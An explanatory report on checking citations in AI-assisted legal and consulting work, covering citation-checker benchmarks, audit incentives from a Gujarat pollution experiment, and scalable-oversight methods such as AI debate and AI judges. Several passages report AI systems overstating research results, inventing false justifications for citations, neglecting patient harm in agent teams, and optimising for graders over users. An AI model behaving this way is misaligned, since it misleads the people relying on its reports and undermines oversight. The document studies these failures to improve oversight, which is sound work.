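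The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim, usually by giving both to a language model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a calculus textbook cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. A model that checks only the topic will accept the citation. Smaller differences are harder to judge. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims, the AI judge has to decide whether a faulty claim overstates a point in the source or adds one that is not there.

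Errors accumulate across the five steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole check would work about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test for legal citation checkers. It has 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain errors. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors of five types in half of them. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, written by older language models, and most are wrong.

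The test covered 390 of the excerpts. The models worked as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and choose what to do next, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error (its precision). Without the search tools, its recall was only 58.2%. Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, used the Opus 4.8 model. It missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised fewer false alarms, with 62.8% recall and 76.1% precision.

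| Type of error | Share found by GPT-5 | Share found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates its ability to catch citations that chatbots invent. To make sure that the test citations were false, the researchers used series of law reports that do not exist. A chatbot's fake citation usually names a real series, and its volume and page numbers may lead to some other case. The misquotations, however, were harder to detect than many real ones, because the researchers changed only a word or two in each.

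GPT-5 ran out of steps before reaching a verdict in 36.7% of its misses. Another 30.6% were reliability failures, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of the excerpts. A higher step limit would probably improve its recall but cost more. Whole briefs would be harder to check than excerpts, since the longest one the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

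The agents also found over ten typing errors that the lawyers who wrote the briefs had missed. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276. Liu and colleagues did not ask lawyers to check the same excerpts, so the scores can't show whether the software is better or worse than a careful person.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, including several in the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues. They may well do better on LePhantomCite, but nobody seems to have published their scores.

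### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain errors. The share is much smaller in most real documents, so a checker's precision is lower on them even if it catches errors and wrongly flags correct citations at the same rates.

Claude Code wrongly flagged roughly 6.4% of the benchmark's sound citations, if each flagged passage counts as one citation. It found 62.8% of the 1,107 errors, which is about 695 correct alarms. If these make up 76.1% of all its alarms, it raised about 913, and about 218 of those were false alarms on the 3,392 sound citations.

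Let p be the share of citations that are false, r the recall, and f the share of sound citations that the checker flags. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If 1% of 10,000 citations are false, the checker would flag 63 of the 100 false citations and 637 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. If 6.57% are false, the rate at which GPT-5.1 invented citations, the checker would raise 413 real alarms and 601 false ones, so about two in five would be real.

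These figures are approximate because a model can flag a case name, a quotation and a holding separately, even if all three belong to one citation. The calculation also applies scores from the 390 test excerpts to the whole benchmark, and recall would change with the mix of errors.

Something similar happened in the second audit of AI survey papers, where only 0.14% of the references that could be checked were fabricated. The first automated pass flagged 49 of 9,012 references as likely fabrications. Only five of those were fabricated, and the pass missed eight other fabrications. Finding all 13 required a review of 326 references, with help from Claude.

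A checker with low precision can still save a lot of work. If a draft had 45 citations and 1.23% of them were fabricated, which is GPT-4o's best rate, Claude Code would flag about three. Checking those at 15 minutes each would take some 50 minutes, compared with more than 11 hours for all 45. The same calculation for GPT-5 suggests that it flagged about 40% of sound citations. In this draft it would flag around 18, which would take four and a half hours to check. A reviewer who has dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss the next alarm without looking.

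### Tests outside law

Software for checking academic references has the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty ones. The sample is small, and the faulty references included real works with wrong details as well as invented works.

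CiteTracer did much better in its developers' own tests. It flagged 97.1% of 957 references that conference organizers had rejected as fabricated, but the collection contained no sound references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%. In a more informative test, Li and colleagues altered some real references and left others correct. CiteTracer caught 99.8% of the references with a false detail. It wrongly called 3.3% of the sound ones hallucinated when it worked from a clean reference file, and 6.8% when it read a PDF. If 1% of references were false, about one in eight of its flags would be correct with PDFs, and nearly one in four with clean files.

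Among general chatbots given the clean file in the same test, GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% of the false references and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught fewer than half. GPTZero's tool, which accepts only PDFs, caught 67% and wrongly flagged 37% of the sound references. Li and colleagues designed both the test and the tool that ranked first, and they scored GPTZero's software without the manual check its staff do before publishing.

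CiteTracer also has a third verdict, for references it can't settle. It gives this verdict to blog posts, software pages and other non-academic sources without trying to verify them. A large part of a consultancy's reference list could get it, and a person would still have to look up each of those references.

### Sources the software cannot reach

A third verdict is useful because a failed search can mean either that the source does not exist or that the database doesn't include it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared an automated lookup with people who labeled the same citations without seeing its results. They agreed only 46% of the time, partly because the lookup could not distinguish between these two cases.

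Free databases have large gaps even for court decisions. CourtListener could not match about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because these used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Of the 132 sound citations of this kind in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 10.9%.

The better agents checked other sources before deciding. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and accepted the citation. The inference was sensible and correct, but relying on it as a rule would be risky because writers copy fake citations from each other, as EY seems to have done with the invented McKinsey report. Claude Code tended to search for the decision's content instead, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the Westlaw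 number in the brief belongs to it.

The agents did poorly on citations to the wrong page largely because page numbers were missing. About a fifth of the decisions they opened had no usable text or no page numbers. A large law firm could connect its checker to Westlaw or Lexis, but a person without a lawyer would struggle to pay for that access. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers charge up to $100 for a single query, and that the federal courts' own system charges by the page.

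Canada has dealt with part of this problem. Its free database, CanLII, is generally complete for decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could write that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But Liu and colleagues note in their blog post that CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a free AI tool can't do that search.

Consultants have no equivalent of CanLII for the studies and reports they cite. A consultancy could make its citations easier to check by saving a copy of every source when somebody first uses it. The software would then compare each citation with the saved copy, and a reference without one would be suspicious.

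### When the model has the right page

Better access to sources would not fix everything. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited source and asked them to decide whether it supported the claim. The test used about 2,750 citations from American court opinions and briefs. Verma left some unchanged and altered others, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number.

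The models caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case came from an unrelated document. On court opinions, they caught 74% to 93% when the new case was one cited nearby, and only 37% to 61% when the case was right but the page was wrong. On briefs, they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Missing page numbers can't explain these failures, because the models were given the page.

In one example, a sentence quoted a rule about reading statements in context but cited a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something that was not there. It gave similar false explanations for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. These explanations could easily mislead a lawyer who reads them instead of the cited page.

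Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. All of them caught more wrong pages but also flagged more sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of the wrong pages in opinions, up from 59%, while its false alarms rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms under either set of instructions, but it caught only about half of the wrong pages in opinions even under the stricter set.

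A wrong page is less serious than a misrepresented holding, since the case may support the claim elsewhere. Some of the substituted pages may also have supported the claim by chance, which would make the models seem less accurate than they are. But the altered citations resemble the real errors that are hardest to catch, in which the source covers the right subject without supporting the writer's claim.

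Software does better when the source is plainly the wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used an AI judge to assess citations to Colombian legal provisions. When an answer cited a provision, the judge's verdict matched that of a team of three legal experts in 91% of cases, and it never flagged a citation that the team had accepted. A wrong article number often leads to an unrelated rule, so these errors may have resembled Verma's easy substitutions more than the wrong pages.

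### Would the producer's own checks be enough?

ABA Journal lists two tools that can do the lookup: CaseRead, which is currently free, and CiteCheck AI, which is free for up to five documents. A lookup would very likely have flagged the non-existent cases in *Lacey* before the lawyers filed the brief. Comparing the title and authors with the publisher's record would have exposed the error in *Concord v. Anthropic*. The software would have listed Deloitte's invented books as sources it could not find, probably alongside some real government documents, and somebody would have had to go through that list.

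The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* would have passed a check that the cited cases exist, because it cited real cases in support of invented law. In *Noland*, the lawyer relied on three more chatbots to check his brief. Searching the decisions for the quoted words would have been a better test.

A lookup catches only citations to sources that do not exist, so its usefulness depends on what share of the errors are of that kind. In the Colombian study, 15 models produced 5,140 citations with an identifying number. Of these, 45.2% led to a real provision that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% referred to a provision that did not exist. A producer that relied on a perfect lookup alone would have caught about one bad citation in 29. The mix of errors varied between models, and GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right.

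A second model can help with the rest. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that requiring a cheaper decision model to agree before accepting a language model's answer halved the wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct answers. This check works to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. The paper advises using disagreements to decide what a lawyer should read first, not to replace the reading.

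Widespread screening would also change which errors reach the public. If producers run a lookup and fix whatever it flags, outsiders who use a similar lookup will find almost nothing, even if misrepresented sources are as common as before.

For misrepresented sources, software may be most useful for speeding up human reading. It could show the reviewer each claim beside the passage meant to support it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that searches a cited paper for up to ten relevant sentences. Because its model sometimes paraphrases or shortens what it finds, the system matches each sentence to the original text before using it. In the study's data, people had marked about seven sentences of evidence per claim. Reading seven sentences takes about a minute, but the reviewer would still have to open the source if the software had picked the wrong ones.

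## Oversight that does not depend on the producer's diligence

Citation software helps only if somebody runs it and reads what it flags, and a producer may have little reason to do either. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a remedy for a similar problem by changing who chose the checkers, who paid them and who checked their work.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to send the environmental regulator a yearly audit by a private firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since the regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

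Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system still produced mostly worthless reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was usually less than the cost of taking the readings, so auditors were evidently skipping some of them. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, most of them only just. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

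The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen half of the plants, so those plants could not choose a lenient one. They paid these auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit. The college engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits called back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

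Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. The estimated fall shrinks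 to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win work. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that picks each plant's auditor.

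### What carries over to a client's report

Internal review resembles Gujarat's old audits. The producer picks the reviewer, pays for the review and can skip it without the client noticing. Deloitte's "independent" review after the Australian scandal had the same weakness, since its own chief risk officer directed it. A client would probably learn more from a checker whom the producer neither picks nor pays, as long as someone repeats part of that checker's work.

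Citations are easier to recheck than emissions. The engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, by which time a plant's emissions could have changed. A published book stays the same, so if one checker finds it in a catalogue and another says it does not exist, one of them has made a mistake.

Other parts of the experiment apply less well to commissioned expert work. The regulator had real power over the plants and had cut off utilities to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A client can usually only withhold a fee or hire someone else next time. The plants were also judged against a numerical pollution limit, whereas two honest specialists may disagree about whether a study supports a recommendation. Paying them to agree might only reward the most conventional reading.

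The auditors also must have known when they were making up readings, whereas the K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* thought someone else had checked the citations. A bonus for accuracy has less effect on people who believe the checking is already done, though it might still have led the lawyers to ask whether it was.

The client is not always neutral either. The Australian department hired Deloitte to assess one of its own systems, which put it partly in the position of the factory. The department could safely choose a reviewer to check the footnotes, but it would be better for an outside body, such as the national audit office, to choose who reviews the conclusions.

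### How many sources a client needs to check

A client without a separate reviewer can open a few of the sources itself. Suppose a report has N references, K of them bad, and the client checks n at random. The chance of finding at least one bad reference is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

GPTZero's count for KPMG's *Total Experience* implies that 40 of its 45 references are bad. At that rate, checking two references at random would find at least one bad one about 99% of the time (1 − 5/45 × 4/44). If 4 of 200 are bad, checking 20 finds one about 35% of the time. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a bad reference, using approximate totals for some documents.

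| Document | Bad references | Checks needed | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG's *Total Experience* | 40 of 45 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| The *Lacey* brief | 9 of 27 | 7 | 1¾ hours |
| Deloitte's final Australian report | 20 of 140 | 19 | 4¾ hours |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 6 of 67 | 26 | 6½ hours |
| A hypothetical long report | 4 of 200 | 105 | 26¼ hours |
| The American report on children's health | 7 of 500 | 174 | 43½ hours |

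"Bad" means different things in different rows. KPMG's 40 bad references include some that were merely too vague to identify. A client who counted only the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinations would have a 59% chance of finding at least one by checking two references, and a 90% chance by checking five.

A morning's spot check would very likely have stopped the KPMG study and the *Lacey* brief, and a full day's would probably have stopped Deloitte's report. Spot checks would do little to catch a handful of fake references in a long report. The chance of finding a single fake is the share of references checked, so a 95% chance requires checking 95% of the list. The scans of academic papers suggest that one or two fakes is more typical.

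A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 14% of the references in a very long list were bad, 20 random checks would find none of them about 5% of the time.

The client can look up every reference and read a sample of the sources to see whether they support the claims. At a minute each, someone could look up all 200 references in the long report in under three and a half hours. Reading the sources is slower, so the client might read every source behind a major recommendation and a random selection of the rest. Random selection matters because a producer could otherwise learn which references get attention. The Australian department's check of links, for instance, missed the invented books.

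If one reference turns out to be invented, the client should send back the whole list, since AI fabrications tend to occur together.

Sampling can also prevent errors that it would be unlikely to find. Suppose a client announces that it will check 20 references at random and keep the final instalment, which was A$97,587 in Deloitte's case, if any is invented. A producer that delivers a list with 4 fakes in 200 has about a 35% chance of being caught, so it loses about A$34,000 on average. The producer could check all 200 references first for A$10,000, at 15 minutes each and A$200 an hour. Doing so would save it money on average if the chance of such a list is above about 30%. The client's own check would take five hours. Gujarat's engineers likewise repeated only a fifth of the readings, though the other changes helped too.

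### Reviewers, rewards, critics and marked passages

A client can also arrange for other people to look for errors, or require the producer to deliver the work in a form that is quicker to check.

| Design | Who pays | Who gains from a find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer chosen by the client | The client | The reviewer, if pay depends on accuracy | Whatever the reviewer skips when nobody re-checks |
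| Reward for finders | The producer, out of its fee | Whoever reports the error first | Private reports, and errors that take long to find |
| Appointed critic | The client | The critic, if the objection holds up | False footnotes that don't affect the argument |
| Linked sources with the passage marked | The producer | Later readers, who save time | Passages out of context, and contrary studies left out |

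A reviewer on a flat fee may be tempted to skimp on checking, just like an employee who has to give up an evening to check citations. To test the reviewer, the client can plant a few false references in the copy it sends and see how many the reviewer catches. It could also hire a rival consultancy, which would want to find faults but might exaggerate them.

Rewards for finding errors would attract people whom no client would think to hire. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. A government could hold back 5% of a consultant's fee to fund similar rewards. On the Australian report that would have been A$22,000, or A$1,100 for each of the 20 or so errors that Christopher Rudge found without pay. With rewards of that size, checking sources at a cost of A$50 each would be profitable if more than about one in 22 was misrepresented.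 Fee shifting gives opposing lawyers a similar incentive, but only after a court has ruled.

The main drawback of offering rewards for finding errors is false alarms. Citation checkers flag many sound references, and people hoping for a reward would send the client all of them. A small deposit, returned if the reported error is real, would discourage this. The government would also have to publish the work. A reward for each error would encourage people to look for easy errors rather than do the slow reading that exposes misrepresented sources, unless the rewards were larger for serious errors.

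An appointed critic attacks the report's argument instead of checking each footnote. A critic of the Australian report might have asked why it cited Terry Carney's article for a strategy on software development. But the opposing lawyers in *Noland* won their case without noticing 21 fabricated quotations, and a critic with one strong objection might also stop looking for other faults. Paying the critic separately for each confirmed fault would give them a reason to continue.

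Marked passages may be the most practical of the four. The producer delivers a copy of or a link to each source, with the supporting sentences highlighted. This takes little work if the writer has the source open when citing it, but much more if nobody has read it, so writers have a reason to read what they cite. If a marked passage takes a minute to compare with the claim, a client could check all 200 references in less time than it would need to check 20 without marked passages. The client would still have to read some of the sources in full, because a passage may be misleading out of context. Marked passages also would not reveal a relevant study that the writer never mentioned.

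### When an AI system does the research

An AI system can also do the research itself, which puts the people who receive the work in much the same position as a client. Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging AI work that remain effective as the work goes beyond what people can check unaided.

People have good reason to check the work of current AI systems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars but achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

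Epoch AI could recognize the exaggeration because it measured the gains itself and had a human result to compare them with. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had a similar advantage. It gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both attempts. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing. Few clients could arrange such a review, because it requires someone who has already done the work.

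### Debate as a counterpart to opposing counsel

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed getting the criticism from another AI. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who could not answer it alone picks the winner. Each system learns from its wins and losses. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

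Suppose one system says that a study supports a report's main recommendation. A second replies that the study found the opposite for the group in question, and cites the page. The first must then concede the point or dispute the second's reading of that page. Each reply narrows the disagreement until the judge has to read only one paragraph, even though the whole report may be too long to check.

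Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick calculations and hears from one adviser can settle any problem in the class NP, where positive answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most researchers believe is much larger. Real debaters are not perfect, so this shows what debate could achieve in principle. In a small experiment, a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters picked them.

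Later tests used language models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges could not see. The debaters could see the stories and quote them, and software marked the quotations that matched the text, so judges could rely on that evidence without trusting either debater. The judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

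Results are less encouraging when the system under supervision is much stronger than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested oversight in four games, rating models on the Elo scale. With a gap of 400 points, at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% in the other three games. Even debate failed almost half the time, which is too often to reassure many clients.

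In debate, as in court, each side gains by exposing flaws that could change the judge's decision, so a debater may ignore a fake footnote if it has an easier way to win. The researcher Beth Barnes described another difficulty in 2020, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. This could easily happen with a report that has 200 references.

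### Can AI judges tell good research from bad?

A person has to judge each debate, and there may be too many debates for people to judge, so developers would like AI models to do it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can recognize good AI safety research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a single researcher confidently rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

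The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the researcher 77% of the time. The other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that a rerun in November put GPT-6.2 Astra below 50% and two other newer models near 50%.

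The human figure covers only pairs chosen because somebody had a strong opinion about them. Across all judgements before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only among judgements that researchers called strongly confident. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model did little written reasoning and had no web search. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' first impressions, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research.

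In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), AI models choosing between two ideas changed their choice when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with a human panel's rankings of research proposals less than individual human reviewers did. The AI judges came closest to people on clarity and detail, and did worse on novelty and feasibility. A judge that is best at assessing clarity and detail is poorly suited to checking AI-generated reports, which are usually clear and detailed whether or not they are right.

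### Naming one agent to be responsible

Developers also divide large tasks among several AI agents, which brings back the problem of reviewers who count on each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the result showed which goal the agents favoured.

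Teams gave much more weight to cost than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was only 3 points when the same model built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from how the model behaves alone.

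Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real patient records or to fix the harm if they found it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for about 84% of the gap. The evidence for the news recommender was weaker.

Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. The researchers tried requiring reviewers to approve each part, telling some of those reviewers to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Together, these two measures brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

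As in *Lacey*, several parties could have checked the whole, but each dealt with only a part. A law firm could copy the remedy by naming one person who must make sure someone has opened each source, and who can stop the filing. That person needs the authority to stop it because an associate who finds a fake case an hour before the deadline may not feel able to hold up a partner's brief.

However, the experiment did not involve citations, and every agent was a version of Claude. It also included ten consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. An independent ethics lead improved Claude Opus 4.1's results on these proposals, but another Claude model scored them. The sepsis result is more convincing because the researchers could count the missed patients.

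### Mathematics, where a computer can check the argument

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three the next day over a sign error. No group of referees could read so many papers quickly, but the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of them came with code that a proof checker could test.

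A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it under fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how carefully they worked or what they stood to gain. A reader can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI, and a proof that depended on a wrong sign would fail. The reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. This mismatch is like citing a real source for the wrong point, but it is much easier to catch, because the reader only has to study a few lines while the computer checks hundreds of pages of proof.

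Somebody has to read the argument in the other 55% or so. Three withdrawals in a day show that outside or internal readers can quickly find errors in work that attracts attention, but they are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the papers without code.

Software can check only part of a consultant's report. It can confirm that a source exists, that a quotation matches and that a table adds up, but it can't derive from fixed rules that a province should train more nurses. A producer can still make more of the report checkable, for example by delivering the spreadsheet behind a cost estimate.

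### Do AI checkers share the producer's blind spots?

Human firms and AI systems both produce polished work that is hard to judge, and both may overstate it, but they respond to different pressures. An AI model has no licence or fee to lose, so a fine can affect only the people who use or build it. Developers can reward a model for accuracy during training, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors for it. But the reward has to come from some check, and the model may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work well. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives one observer's impression of this risk in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

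AI checkers may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the work, especially if both are copies of one model. If two copies debate each other, neither can point out a mistake that both fail to recognize. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but two specialists from different universities have probably read different things.

The evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap, but only partly. Chatbots from three other companies failed to stop the fake quotations in *Noland*. However, requiring a second model to agree halved the wrong citations in *Commit or Abstain?*. A second model from a different developer is therefore worth having, but its errors can't be assumed to be independent of the first model's.

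It helps more to give the checker evidence that the producer did not use and that the producer's account can't alter. The sepsis agents found the harm when they ran the software on patient records, and Epoch AI measured what the agents' techniques achieved instead of relying on the write-ups.

AI checkers also cost less to test than human reviewers. A client can plant thousands of false references of every type in old reports, run the checker and learn which types it misses. Law firms rarely seem to test their partners this way. The results apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so the client would still need a specialist to read some of the real reports in full.
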